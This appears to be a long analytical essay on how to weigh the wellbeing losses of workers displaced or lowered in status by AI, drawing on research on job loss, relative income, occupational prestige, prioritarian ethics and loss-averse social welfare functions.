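Low-paid and better-paid workers may lose similar percentages of their earnings after losing a job. Evan Rose and Yotam Shem-Tov (2023) studied Americans who lost jobs when their firms shrank. Full-time workers on $15 an hour or less were earning 13 percent less six years later, and those who had earned $15 to $30 an hour had lost a comparable share. With logarithmic utility, losing the same percentage of income means losing the same amount of utility, so on this evidence the better-paid worker's loss counts for no more than the lower-paid worker's. However, $30 an hour is only about $62,000 a year, and the result may not hold at $120,000.

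The lower-paid workers mostly ended up with fewer hours or no job, while the better-paid ones mostly worked for a lower hourly wage. Time without work lowers life satisfaction most, so the same percentage loss probably does more harm to the lower-paid group than to, for example, well-paid programmers who end up in duller jobs at two-thirds of the salary.

Some employers pay more than others for the same skills, and workers who leave those firms can lose more pay. Sullivan and von Wachter's results suggest that their health suffers more too. Many people at large technology companies could be in this position. AI may also lower the value of a skill everywhere at once, in which case workers can't avoid the loss by moving to a similar firm.

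There is little evidence on how losing a job affects the wellbeing of high earners. Clark and colleagues left the question of whether more educated people adapt differently to later research. Only 14 percent of the unemployed people in the German diary study had a degree, compared with 55 percent of the employees. Someone earning $120,000 probably has more savings to live on during a search, and may also have enjoyed work more than the average German employee did in 2008. If they did enjoy it more, they would lose more pleasant hours along with the job, and the finding that unemployed people's days are as pleasant as anyone else's would not apply to them.

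### People who lose jobs to AI

No study published by late 2026 appears to follow the wellbeing of people displaced by AI from before they lost their jobs to some time afterward. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* predicts that their daily feelings will hold up while their life satisfaction and health decline, but this appears to be untested. The closest thing to data is a report on what workers believe. Human Resources Director's *AI layoffs shatter trust in corporate leadership* (August 2026) reported that more than half of laid-off workers suspected they had lost their jobs because of AI. This does not establish that AI was the cause or measure how those workers are doing a year later.

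Researchers could do the missing study with household panels like the German one, which already record occupation, income and satisfaction every year. They could compare people in exposed occupations with similar people in other occupations, before and after AI spread. They would also have to include people who were never hired, because research on layoffs covers only people who had jobs, and American payroll data show that firms have cut the hiring of young people more than they have laid off staff.

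Until someone does this, the evidence has to come from older cases, which differ in an important way. Workers who lose their jobs when a plant closes can look for the same kind of work elsewhere, but if their whole occupation is shrinking, they may have to start again in a different one. Britain's coal industry lost most of its jobs from the 1980s on. A third of the men who worked as miners in 1981 had a job in 1991, compared with half of men the same age in other occupations.

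But losing a job may hurt less when many people lose theirs together. Andrew Clark found in British data from the 1990s that unemployed people were happier when more people in their region or household were also out of work. That fits the German retirement result, since joblessness is easier to bear when nobody treats it as a personal failure. If AI put a large share of programmers out of work, each might feel less ashamed but would also face more competition for the remaining jobs.

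## Wellbeing after losing status

A worker can lose status while keeping the same job and pay, for example if colleagues' salaries pull ahead or clients stop valuing a skill that took ten years to learn. In the numerical case, the worker loses only money. If the worker also loses status, and people get used to lower pay sooner than to lower status, counting only the $40,000 leaves out the longer-lasting harm.

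### How researchers measure status

Relative income compares a person's pay with that of a reference group, such as neighbours or colleagues, as a gap in dollars or as a rank. Occupational prestige is a score for a job, regardless of who holds it. Di Tella and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 90 that the sociologist Donald Treiman built in 1977 from surveys in about sixty countries. On that scale, self-employed people in business services score 78 and those who run food shops score 44. Researchers can also ask people to place themselves on a ladder from the bottom of society to the top.

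AI could change one of these measures without changing the others. Suppose software lets a junior lawyer draft contracts as well as a senior partner, whose pay stays the same. The partner's relative income falls only if the junior gets a raise. The prestige score for lawyers doesn't change, because it comes from surveys taken decades ago. The partner may immediately rate themselves lower on the ladder, though ladder ratings are as open to scale norming as ratings of life satisfaction.

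The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) cites research by Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, who found that men without a college degree in the United States and many European countries place themselves much lower on a ladder of social status than such men did in the early 1990s. The essay is about people who fear losing roles and routines they value, which can happen without material hardship.

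### Earning less than the people nearby

*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2005) matched survey answers from almost 9,000 Americans to average earnings in their localities of about 150,000 people. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy, and a rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness by roughly as much as an equal fall in a person's own income. The effect was larger for people who socialised more in the neighbourhood, which suggests that comparison matters and that higher local prices do not fully explain the effect.

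Neighbourhoods differ in many ways, so an experiment is more convincing. In *Inequality at Work* (2012), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about a newspaper website that made it easy to look up the salaries of California's public employees. A few days later, they surveyed both the staff they had emailed and those they had not. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19 percent to almost 50 percent, and most of the new users looked up people in their own department.

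The email changed nobody's pay, but it lowered satisfaction with work and pay by a tenth of a standard deviation among staff who earned less than the median for their department and type of job. It also raised the share of them who said they were very likely to look for another job by 4.3 percentage points, or a fifth, compared with similar staff who got no email. Those above the median were no more satisfied than before. The harm fell mainly on the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and rank predicted it better than the size of the pay gap did.

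Learning that colleagues earn more could instead have pleased workers, if they saw those salaries as a sign of what they might earn later. Card and colleagues think that dislike of lower relative pay fits their data better, but they could not rule out that some staff expected to earn more in future and were still annoyed. Only about one employee in five answered the survey, which asked about satisfaction with work rather than the broader question of satisfaction with life.

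In 2001, Norwegian tax records became easy to search online, so anyone could look up a neighbour's income. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that this widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29 percent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. The rich may have felt better, the poor may have felt worse, or both. Either way, the visibility of income differences affected wellbeing, in addition to the differences themselves, so a pay cut that nobody hears about probably lowers a worker's standing less than one that everybody knows about.

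### One person's fall is another's rise

In a town of 1,000 households, 100 of which have incomes between $80,000 and $120,000, a worker whose income falls from $120,000 to $80,000 drops 100 places. Each of those 100 households moves up one, so the sum of the ranks stays the same. This complicates the comparisons in *Mortality, morbidity and occupational decline* (2023), a Swedish study of the health of people in shrinking occupations. As these people lose relative status, workers in other occupations gain it, which may slightly improve those workers' health. The health gap between the two groups could therefore overstate the harm to people in shrinking occupations.

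If people cared only about how far their income was above or below the local average, no change in incomes could raise total wellbeing, because these distances always add up to zero. Neither the worker's loss nor the households' gains would affect the total. Luttmer's estimate that neighbours' earnings matter about as much as one's own comes close to implying this.

But even when gains and losses in rank balance out, their effects on wellbeing may not. In the California experiment, the lower-paid half became less satisfied and the higher-paid half became no more satisfied. This resembles loss aversion with colleagues' pay as the reference point. If changes in rank work the same way, any reshuffling does net harm, no matter who moves up. For prestige, however, Di Tella and colleagues found no clear sign that a fall matters more than a rise, only a weak hint that people are less happy in the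 year before their prestige drops.

AI can also reduce the total prestige that workers hold. When one lawyer replaces another, the newcomer takes over a respected post, but if AI does the work instead, the post may disappear without anyone gaining its status.

### Falls in prestige seem to last

Higher income made Germans more satisfied for a while, but most of that gain faded within four years. Di Tella and colleagues ran the same test on prestige. A one-unit rise in the logarithm of the prestige score was associated with 0.16 extra points of life satisfaction in the first year and 0.24 after four years. The table applies both sets of estimates to the worker's pay cut and to a steep fall in prestige, from 78 to 44.

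| Years after the change | Pay falls from $120,000 to $80,000 | Prestige falls from 78 to 44 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 4 | −0.03 | −0.14 |

Both changes hurt equally at first, and by the fourth year the fall in prestige hurts about four times as much.

These numbers are uncertain. Each yearly estimate for prestige has a margin of error nearly as large as the estimate, partly because a person's score was the same as the year before in 81 percent of cases. Di Tella and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that people don't adapt to prestige, but this doesn't show that people never adapt. When they used three past years instead of four, the effect of prestige fell from 0.11 to 0.10 and the effect of income fell from 0.25 to 0.14, so the contrast remained but was smaller.

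The paper's best-known comparison is even less reliable. In the first year, one standard deviation of prestige was worth as much to wellbeing as 52 percent of a standard deviation of income, and over five years it was worth as much as 285 percent. The second figure comes from dividing by a long-run income effect of 0.02, which chance could easily explain. Averaging over four years instead of five lowers it to about 67 percent. The pattern also varies with politics, since right-wing voters got used to changes in status but left-wing voters did not.

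A larger difficulty in applying the estimates to AI is that the score is assigned to the occupation, so it changes only when a person moves to a different kind of job. The estimates cover a lawyer who becomes a shopkeeper, but they don't cover one who stays a lawyer while the public loses respect for legal drafting.

### Staying in a shrinking occupation

Among people in that position, researchers have studied routine workers most closely, such as office clerks, bank tellers and skilled factory workers. Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, followed them in panel surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Few of them lost their jobs to a machine, and many stayed until retirement. Routine work has shrunk a great deal, mainly because too few new workers replaced those who left. American payroll data now show something similar in the jobs most exposed to AI.

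Kurer compared workers who stayed in routine jobs with those who moved to other work or became unemployed. Losing a job tended to lead to economic demands, while staying in a declining occupation made people worry about their place in society and drew them towards socially conservative and right-wing populist parties. Kurer concludes that a sense of relative decline drives this support, rather than poverty or unemployment. *Who Is Left Behind* supports this conclusion using a measure of a person's position in the income distribution, which separates losing economic status from having less money.

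The jobs themselves may also get worse. *Technology and precariousness* cites evidence that automation is associated with fewer chances of promotion for routine workers and a shift to tasks that employers value less.

Votes are indirect evidence about wellbeing, since people can vote for a populist party without being unhappy. Routine workers are also mostly lower middle class, so a programmer on $120,000 may react differently. Starting from a higher position could make the loss easier to bear, or it could raise the standard the programmer judges it by. Kurer and van Staalduinen call the gap between the status people expected as children and the status they reach "status discordance". This measure takes the family home as the reference point, so the 23-year-old working in a shop may have lost status as well as expected pay.

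### When AI helps weaker performers most

AI can lower a professional's relative position without lowering anyone's output. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Newer and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Similarly, an experiment published in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group found that, on tasks that suited the model, below-average consultants' work improved by 43 percent and above-average consultants' work by 17 percent.

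If two consultants' work scores 40 and 60, those gains would raise their scores to 57 and 70. Both would produce more, but the better one's lead would shrink from 20 points to 13. Whether this hurts the stronger consultant depends on whether people compare ranks or gaps. The order hasn't changed, and rank mattered more than the gap in the California experiment, so the stronger consultant might hardly mind. But if a third consultant had scored 58 and refused to use AI, the weaker consultant would now be only a point behind, and a slightly better tool would put the weaker one ahead.

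Pay has not clearly changed in line with these experimental results. In early evidence, senior salaries in roles exposed to AI have held steady or risen. Employers may value the work experienced staff do beyond the tasks researchers test, or pay may be slow to adjust.

There is little good evidence on how professionals feel about losing status. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll reported in 2025, from four experiments with about 4,400 participants, that people judge colleagues who use AI at work to be lazier and less competent than those who get other kinds of help. Experts may therefore lose respect if they use AI, but refusing it may mean losing their lead over others. Late in 2025, Anthropic used its own model to interview 1,250 professionals, and 69 percent mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work. The most quoted result, that 82 percent of scientists at a materials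 laboratory became less satisfied with their work after an AI tool arrived, should no longer count as evidence. It comes from a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, and MIT announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

### Whether a planner should count lost status

The argument for counting the pain of losing status is that the suffering is real, and a planner who adds up wellbeing has no obvious reason to treat unhappiness differently depending on its cause. If falling behind colleagues hurts for years, leaving that pain out understates the harm a technology does.

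Counting lost status consistently doesn't favour the well-off worker, however. If relative income matters, the worker's old salary made every lower-paid neighbour a little less happy, and the fall to $80,000 reduces that effect. The economist Robert Frank has used this kind of reasoning to argue for higher taxes on the spending of the rich. A planner who counts the worker's loss of rank but not the neighbours' gain is biased toward the worker.

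The objection in principle to counting this unhappiness is that some of it is resentment. Suppose that AI tutors help poor children into professions that used to belong to richer families. Some of those families would be unhappy about this, and a planner who counted their unhappiness would treat the children's progress as partly a harm. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth points out that being a man and being White were historically sources of status, so some of the standing that people now miss depended on others having less of it. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed leaving out envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards everyone and cannot oblige anyone to serve another person's ill will.

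But losing status involves more than envy. A translator whose clients stop calling has lost the experience of being useful, and would miss it even without knowing how anyone else was doing. The California staff, by contrast, became unhappy only when they learned what their colleagues earned. If that unhappiness counts in full, hiding salaries makes people better off, and Card and colleagues note that about a third of American companies have forbidden staff to discuss their pay. But some of the California staff's annoyance may have been a fair complaint about unequal pay for the same work, which employers should answer with a raise rather than secrecy.

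A planner can reasonably count workers' lost usefulness but not their discomfort at other people catching up. The available estimates don't separate the two. Prestige scores and ladder ratings combine them, and Luttmer's study of neighbours' earnings mostly measures comparison with others. Putting any of these estimates straight into a social welfare function would therefore be a mistake.

### What money can restore

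If the effect of losing status lasts while the effect of extra money fades, compensating people with cash is expensive. By Di Tella and colleagues' first-year estimates, raising the worker's income from $80,000 to about $119,000 would offset the fall in prestige from 78 to 44. After four years, it would take an income of about $445,000. But with the estimates that use three past years, about $120,000 would still be enough, so the size of the problem is very uncertain.

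The same estimates change the numerical comparison. After four years, the 40 households together gain about 0.16 points of life satisfaction a year, while the pay cut lowers the worker's by 0.03. If the worker has also suffered that fall in prestige, the total loss is 0.17, roughly equal to the households' gain. This comparison treats the households as average Germans, although poorer people probably get more lasting satisfaction from extra income. It also takes the prestige estimate at face value, including the part due to resentment.

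The test of potential compensation assumes that some sum of money would fully compensate the loser, but for lost status that sum may exceed what the winners have gained. Drawing on political evidence, Kurer similarly suggests that traditional welfare policy may do little against right-wing populism, because populists' supporters are not mainly short of money. Someone whose skill has lost its value needs another role that people respect. Money can help by paying for retraining, or for early retirement like that of the unemployed Germans.

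## Priority to the worse off

The comparisons of life satisfaction so far have counted a tenth of a point as equally important whoever gains or loses it. Prioritarians think it matters more when the person gaining or losing it has a life that is going badly. In the numerical case, this strengthens the households' claim because they are poorer. It can also strengthen a displaced worker's claim, if losing a job has left that worker worse off than people with less money.

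### Parfit's priority view

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) begins with a father who has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The healthy child will flourish if the family moves to a suburb, and the other can get special treatment if it moves to a city. Suppose the children's levels of wellbeing would be 25 and 9 in the suburb, and 20 and 10 in the city. The total is higher in the suburb, but many people feel that the father has a reason to choose the city. One possible explanation is that they think inequality between the children is bad. Parfit proposed another, the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

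The two explanations differ because egalitarians compare people with one another, while prioritarians look only at how well off each person is. Parfit compared this with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. For prioritarians, a gain to a household on $20,000 likewise matters just as much whether or not anyone else earns $120,000.

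Suppose that AI cut the worker's pay to $80,000 and made nothing cheaper. Incomes would be more equal, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must count the change as good in one respect, even if they think it bad overall. Parfit called this the levelling down objection. Prioritarians would count the change only as a loss. Parfit (2012) argues in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that the objection has considerable force but is not decisive, since it is not absurd to see something good in equality. The objection is relevant here because AI could narrow the gap between office workers and everyone else just by making office workers poorer.

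Prioritarianism also differs from diminishing marginal utility, which is about how much good a dollar does. Prioritarians add that a given amount of good matters less morally when it goes to someone better off. Parfit noted that diminishing marginal utility has exceptions. For instance, a worker with a large mortgage may get more out of $1,000 than a frugal household on a lower income. The prioritarian claim has no such exceptions because it doesn't depend on what people do with money. It also applies across national borders, so a prioritarian planner would have to count the benefits of a cheaper service in Lagos that a British appraisal leaves out.

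### The formula, and the case without loss weights

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formula:

W = Σ g(w)

Here w is one person's wellbeing, and Σ means adding up over everyone. The function g rises with wellbeing, so every benefit counts, but it flattens out (it is concave), so the same benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. If g were a straight line, W would be Bentham's plain sum of wellbeing.

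Economists often skip wellbeing and work directly with income, c, in a form that Anthony Atkinson made standard:

W = Σ c^(1−η) ÷ (1−η), or Σ ln c when η = 1

An extra dollar then has a weight of c^−η. This formula combines the two reasons for favouring the poor, since a high η could mean that extra money does little for the rich or that benefits to them matter less. Layard and Oparina (2026) point out in *What is the public's social welfare function?* that economists usually have only diminishing marginal utility in mind. On that reading, the formula is Bentham's sum of utilities, with each person's utility calculated from their income.

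With η = 1, the worker in the numerical case loses ln(120 ÷ 80) = 0.405, and each of the 40 households gains ln(21 ÷ 20) = 0.0488. The households' combined gain is 1.95, which is 4.8 times the worker's loss. One way to add priority is to set wellbeing equal to the logarithm of income in thousands of dollars and make g another logarithm.

| | w before | w after | g(w) before | g(w) after | Change in g(w) |
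| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The worker | 4.787 | 4.382 | 1.566 | 1.478 | −0.088 |
| Each of 40 households | 2.996 | 3.045 | 1.097 | 1.113 | +0.016 (40 households: +0.646) |
| Variant: one shareholder | 6.215 | 6.292 | 1.827 | 1.839 | +0.012 |

With priority added, the households' gains outweigh the loss by a factor of 7.3. In the variant, the worker's loss was already larger than the shareholder's gain before adding priority (0.405 against 0.077), and with priority it is about seven times as large as the gain.

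The figure of 7.3 depends on the income at which wellbeing is set to zero. Measuring income in thousands puts that point at $1,000 a year. The factor would be 5.6 if it were $1 a year and 15.3 if it were $10,000. Without g, this choice makes no difference. Adding priority always moves the result towards the households, but the size of the shift depends on where zero is set.

The result also depends on adding up many small benefits. Even with priority, it takes gains to six households to outweigh the worker's loss (nine without priority). Someone who doubts that small gains to many people can justify a large loss to one will not be persuaded by either figure. A stricter rule, leximin, avoids adding up benefits by ranking outcomes by the position of the worst-off person. But it implies that a saving of one cent per household would justify any fall that left the worker above $20,000, which few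 people accept.

### A fall has no weight as a fall

Suppose a worker's income falls from $120,000 to $80,000 while someone else's rises from $80,000 to $120,000. A prioritarian who measures wellbeing by income alone has to be indifferent to this swap, because the pattern of incomes is unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle behind this Anonymity, which holds that only the pattern of wellbeing counts, not who has which place in it. Anyone who gives losses extra weight has to regard the swap as a change for the worse.

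The "before" column in the table stands in for the future without AI rather than for past income, because a planner deciding about AI compares a future with it and a future without it. A 23-year-old who would have earned $120,000 without AI but earns $80,000 with it counts as much as the worker whose pay fell. In Parfit's view, what is bad for the worse off is that they are "worse off than they might have been", which is true of both people. Giving extra weight to falls from past income would protect only the older worker, although American payroll data suggest that young people have lost the most so far.

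Matthew Adler, who has done much to develop the theory, argues that each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. The claim may be stronger if they have more at stake or are worse off. The worker has a claim against the change, and every household has a claim in its favour. These claims don't depend on whether anyone earned their income or relied on a promise.

### When wellbeing depends on a reference point

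Prioritarians have to take their measure of wellbeing from somewhere else, and losses can come back in there. If loss aversion is a real preference and λ = 2, a simple version for someone whose income is below their reference point r is

w = ln c − (ln r − ln c)

The worker's wellbeing then falls to 3.98, the level of someone who has long lived on $53,300, instead of 4.38. The fall in g(w) is 2.1 times as large as before. It more than doubles because the worker is now worse off and gets a little more priority. The households' advantage shrinks from 7.3 to 3.5, and a much larger λ would be needed to reverse the result.

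A deeper fall shows a problem with this approach. If the worker's income dropped from $120,000 to $49,000, the formula would put the worker level with a household used to living on $20,000, although the worker could still buy more than twice as much. Below $49,000, a prioritarian planner would have to treat the worker as worse off than the household. The household would have lost its priority by getting used to being poor, a problem that adaptive preferences cause for any measure based on feelings. The problem fades if reference points move. If half of the gap closes each year, a year later the worker is level with someone settled on about $28,000.

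The case for the displaced worker is stronger if it rests on unemployment, because it then doesn't depend on λ. The long-term unemployed in the German diary study rated their lives at 4.6 on average. A displaced worker who fell that low would be worse off than a cleaner who has a job and rates life at 6, so on a prioritarian view a benefit to the worker would matter more than an equal benefit to the cleaner. Layard and Oparina object to measuring welfare by income because it "cannot reflect the impact on utility of being sick or sacked".

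### Whole lives and single years

The standard formula uses wellbeing over a whole life. Parfit also described Temporal Prioritarians, who give priority to people who are badly off at the time they receive a benefit, and Double Prioritarians, who consider both wellbeing at that time and wellbeing over a whole life.

Suppose a worker earned $120,000 for thirty years, lost the job to AI, never found another, and will live on $15,000 for the ten years until a pension starts. A charity can give $1,000 to this worker or to a household that has always had $20,000. A Temporal Prioritarian who uses the double logarithm would choose the worker, because the worker's current income is lower and the benefit would count for about 46 percent more. A Whole Life Prioritarian would consider all forty years, which are about as good for the worker, on average, as forty years on $71,000. The household's benefit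 would then count for about 8 percent more, even though the $1,000 does more for the worker.

Parfit tested this choice by comparing two programs, one to treat a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and one to give the poor seaside holidays. Everyone involved would prefer a holiday to that amount of pain relief, so treating the illness gives a smaller benefit to people whose lives are better overall. Parfit thought it reasonable to treat the illness anyway, but not egalitarian in any way. He also described a case closer to the worker's, in which Ruth is suffering now but has had the better life, and Jane is happy now but has had the worse one. A Double Prioritarian considers both how they are doing now and how their lives have gone overall, and helps whoever is further behind on balance.

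The whole-life version seems right about savings. Someone with thirty good years behind them has had the chance to pay off a house, and a planner who looks only at this year's income misses that. But the whole-life version seems wrong about hardship that past money can't relieve, such as being ill and alone at 58. It also gives more weight to the young. If AI keeps a 23-year-old from ever getting a well-paid job, it lowers their earnings for forty years, compared with ten for someone ten years from retirement, and they have no good years behind them to make up for it.

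### One person's risk and another person's loss

The most discussed objection to prioritarianism comes from Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. In their example, a person has an even chance of developing a very severe impairment that would keep her in bed most of the time or a slight one that would limit how far she can walk. She must choose a treatment before she knows which it will be. One treatment would make the very severe impairment somewhat milder, and the other would cure the slight one. She is indifferent between them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a stranger who chooses for her can reasonably be indifferent too.

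Now suppose the stranger is choosing for a group, half of whom will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger should choose the treatment for the very severe impairment. Prioritarians would choose it in both situations. According to Otsuka and Voorhoeve, prioritarians overlook that a single person who runs a risk also has a chance of a gain, whereas in the group some people bear the loss and others get the gain.

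The same problem arises with AI. A worker with logarithmic utility who earns $120,000 would be indifferent between keeping that income and taking an even chance of falling to $80,000 or rising to $180,000. In a second case, two such workers earn $120,000, and one will certainly fall to $80,000 while the other rises to $180,000. In both cases, Bentham's sum is the same as if nothing had changed, and the prioritarian score, using the double logarithm, is slightly lower. If both workers faced the gamble, a prioritarian would have exactly as much reason to spare them as to prevent one worker's certain loss for the other's gain. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would object much more strongly to the second case, because one worker gains at the other's expense.

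Parfit replied with an example about two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at level 10 and the other at level 80, but nobody knows which. Someone can either raise the badly-off one from 10 to 20 or raise the well-off one from 80 to 91. Otsuka agrees that it is right to help the badly-off one. Parfit then takes Ted out of the example. Tom still has an even chance of being at 10 or at 80, and the choice is the same for him as before, so it is hard to see why the right answer should change. Parfit also thinks people ought to be cautious when they choose for someone whose wishes they don't know. If Tom can say what he wants, respect for his autonomy may settle the matter, even if he prefers to gamble on the larger gain. On this view, a worker may bet their own career on AI, but an employer may not make that bet for them.

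*In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) questions the starting point of Otsuka and Voorhoeve's argument. They offer survey evidence for the judgement about the group, but not for the judgement about the single patient. Porter finds it quite natural to spare someone the risk of a life in bed, even if that person is indifferent. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's second argument, that losses should weigh more once different people bear them, assumes the same disputed judgement.

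Some prioritarians avoid the objection by applying g to each person's expected wellbeing rather than to their final wellbeing. This "ex ante" version accepts the worker's gamble, but it has a drawback. Suppose a coin flip will put one of two people at 80 and the other at 20. Each can expect 50, so an ex ante prioritarian considers the coin flip as good as giving both 50 for certain, although one of them is sure to end up at 20. Similarly, before firms deploy an AI system, nobody may know which office workers will lose. An ex ante planner could then approve the deployment because everyone's prospects look acceptable, while an "ex post" planner would focus on the people who will be worse off, whoever they turn out to be.

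### How much priority the public would give

In August 2025, Layard and Oparina asked a representative YouGov sample of 2,068 British adults how much priority they would give to the worse off. Participants first rated their own lives from 0 to 10 and saw how the rest of the population had answered. The researchers then asked them to suppose that helping someone move from 2 to 3 was worth 100 units, and to value each higher step from 0 to 100.

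| Step in life satisfaction | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median value | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

The answers fit an Atkinson formula applied to life satisfaction, with an inequality aversion of 0.48. This number, which Layard and Oparina call α, is separate from η because the participants were judging improvements in people's lives, not in their incomes. Since α is close to 0.5, g is roughly a square root.

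A fifth of participants said the questions made no sense to them at all, and this group valued the higher steps no less than the lower ones (α = −0.10). Among those who found the questions completely clear, α was 0.61, so the average may understate how much priority people want to give. But it may also overstate it, because nobody could rate any step above the 100 units for moving from 2 to 3. The happiest participants were the least concerned about inequality. People in households with £60,000 a year or more were slightly more concerned than those with less than £20,000.

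These weights change the numerical case very little, because the ratings of rich and poor people are much closer together than their incomes. Suppose the worker starts at 8 and the households at 6. A point counts for 60 in the worker's range and 69 in the households', so in the first year the households' advantage grows only from a factor of 1.9 to about 2.2. The weights would matter more when comparing people in misery with everyone else. Layard and Oparina calculate that raising 1,000 people from 2 to 3 would be worth more than raising 1,500 people from 8 to 9.

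Gambles give a much higher estimate. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 British adults to imagine lives ranging from having a job they love to being too ill to work. As policymakers, participants chose between giving everyone the same life and leaving some people better off and others worse off. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. In choices that didn't involve anyone's death, 87 percent of participants were averse to inequality, whatever their politics. The median participant gave a step down about four times the weight of a step up, compared with 2.2 times in gambles about their own life.

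If a rise from 2 to 4 is worth 100, Layard and Oparina's participants valued a rise from 8 to 10 at more than 50, but Cooper's valued it at only about 2 to 12. Part of the difference probably arises because some of Cooper's gambles involved odds as low as one in a million, which people tend to overweight. Cooper and colleagues found weaker aversion when they corrected for this. Loss aversion could be another cause. Each gamble started from a guaranteed outcome, so a step down was both a worse life and a loss, and it is impossible to tell from the answers which one participants minded. Layard and Oparina asked only about improvements, so their figure is the better guide to priority alone.

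Cooper's results offer some support to Otsuka and Voorhoeve. Seventy-three percent of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. Most people therefore seem to think that a loss to one person for another's benefit is worse than a risk that one person runs alone.

### Weights in official rules

Governments that use distributional weights apply them to incomes. HM Treasury's η of 1.3 gives the households' gains 7.7 times the weight of the worker's loss. Fixing everyone's weight at their starting income would give 10.3, because that method ignores how much more the worker's last lost dollars matter. Layard and Oparina describe life satisfaction as the implicit goal of the Treasury's rules, but British evaluations usually count a point of satisfaction equally whoever gains it. They therefore include diminishing marginal utility but give no extra priority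 to the worse off.

The United States briefly allowed similar weights. In November 2023, the White House's Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its instructions for analyzing the costs and benefits of federal regulations. The revision let agencies weight costs and benefits by income and recommended an η of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 version, in which agencies describe who gains and who loses separately from the total costs and benefits.

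| Rule | Households' gains ÷ worker's loss | Worker's loss ÷ shareholder's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every dollar equal (η = 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logarithm of income (η = 1) | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Square root of log income (close to the British public's α) | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Double logarithm | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| HM Treasury (η = 1.3) | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Circular A-4 of 2023 (η = 1.4) | 9.0 | 10.3 |

Every rule that gives more weight to poorer people favours the households over the worker and the worker over the shareholder. A higher η strengthens both preferences, so the result depends mostly on where the money goes. If the households and the shareholder divide the $40,000, the share that must reach the households to outweigh the worker's loss is 17 percent with logarithmic utility and 11 percent, or about $113 per household, with the Treasury's η.

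## Social welfare functions that count losses themselves

Prioritarians look at how well off people end up, so they give no weight to the loss itself. In 1974 the trade economist Max Corden described a government with a conservative social welfare function, which gives a high weight to falls in any group's income and a low weight to rises. Corden had tariffs in mind, and economists have mostly used the idea to explain why governments protect shrinking industries.

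### Corden's rule and trade protection

The government in Corden's account tries to avoid "any significant absolute reductions in real incomes" for any sizeable section of the community. One programmer whose pay falls because of AI is not a section of the community, but programmers as a profession might be. Only absolute reductions count, so a lawyer who keeps the same pay while juniors catch up has not suffered a loss under this rule. Because the rule is about groups, it could cover a profession whose new recruits earn less each year, even if nobody already in it has taken a pay cut.

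Freund and Özden (2008), in *Trade Policy and Loss Aversion*, try to explain trade protection without assuming it. They object that Corden chose his rule to fit what governments do, rather than deriving it from what individual people want. They instead assume that people are averse to losing income from their own industry, and that the government adds up everyone's welfare, including those feelings of loss.

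Suppose the world price of steel falls from $100 to $95. A $5 tariff would keep the domestic price at $100. A tariff that small does little damage because it barely changes what people buy. The first dollars of lost income also hurt the most, a pattern Kahneman and Tversky call diminishing sensitivity. So the government offsets the whole fall, which Freund and Özden call compensating protection. If the price drops to $50 instead, a full offset distorts the market far more, and the last dollars of lost income hurt less than the first. The government then offsets only part of the fall, and moves back towards free trade as the industry shrinks.

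Protection also tends to last, because people come to expect the income it gives them and would feel its removal as a loss. Ordinary lobbying models do not easily explain either pattern. In those models, a shrinking industry gets less protection because it has less output to sell at the higher price. *The effects of loss aversion on trade policy* (Tovar 2009) also shows that declining industries get more protection if people are loss-averse enough.

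This is a good account of politics but a weaker guide to what a government should do. Using it as a guide means counting loss aversion as part of welfare, which is disputed. Freund and Özden also accept that taxing the winners to subsidise the losers would always be more efficient than a tariff, but they assume that a tariff is the only tool available.

### Putting a number on the weight

To apply the idea to the worker and the 40 households, we need values for "high" and "low". *The conservative social welfare function*, by the economist Nathan Smith, gives one version on Open Borders, a website that campaigns for free migration. Society adds up a score for each person's change in utility, and a fall lowers the total much more than an equal rise raises it. Smith's example is a world without migration controls. By one estimate it would roughly double world output, but it would lower the wages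 of workers who stay where they are, so a conservative society might refuse it.

A simpler rule multiplies each loser's fall in utility by λ and leaves the winners' gains alone:

change in social welfare = total rise in winners' utility − λ × total fall in losers' utility

The change passes if the winners' total rise is more than λ times the losers' total fall. The break-even λ, the weight at which the planner is indifferent, is the winners' total rise divided by the losers' total fall. The table uses Atkinson's formula for utility.

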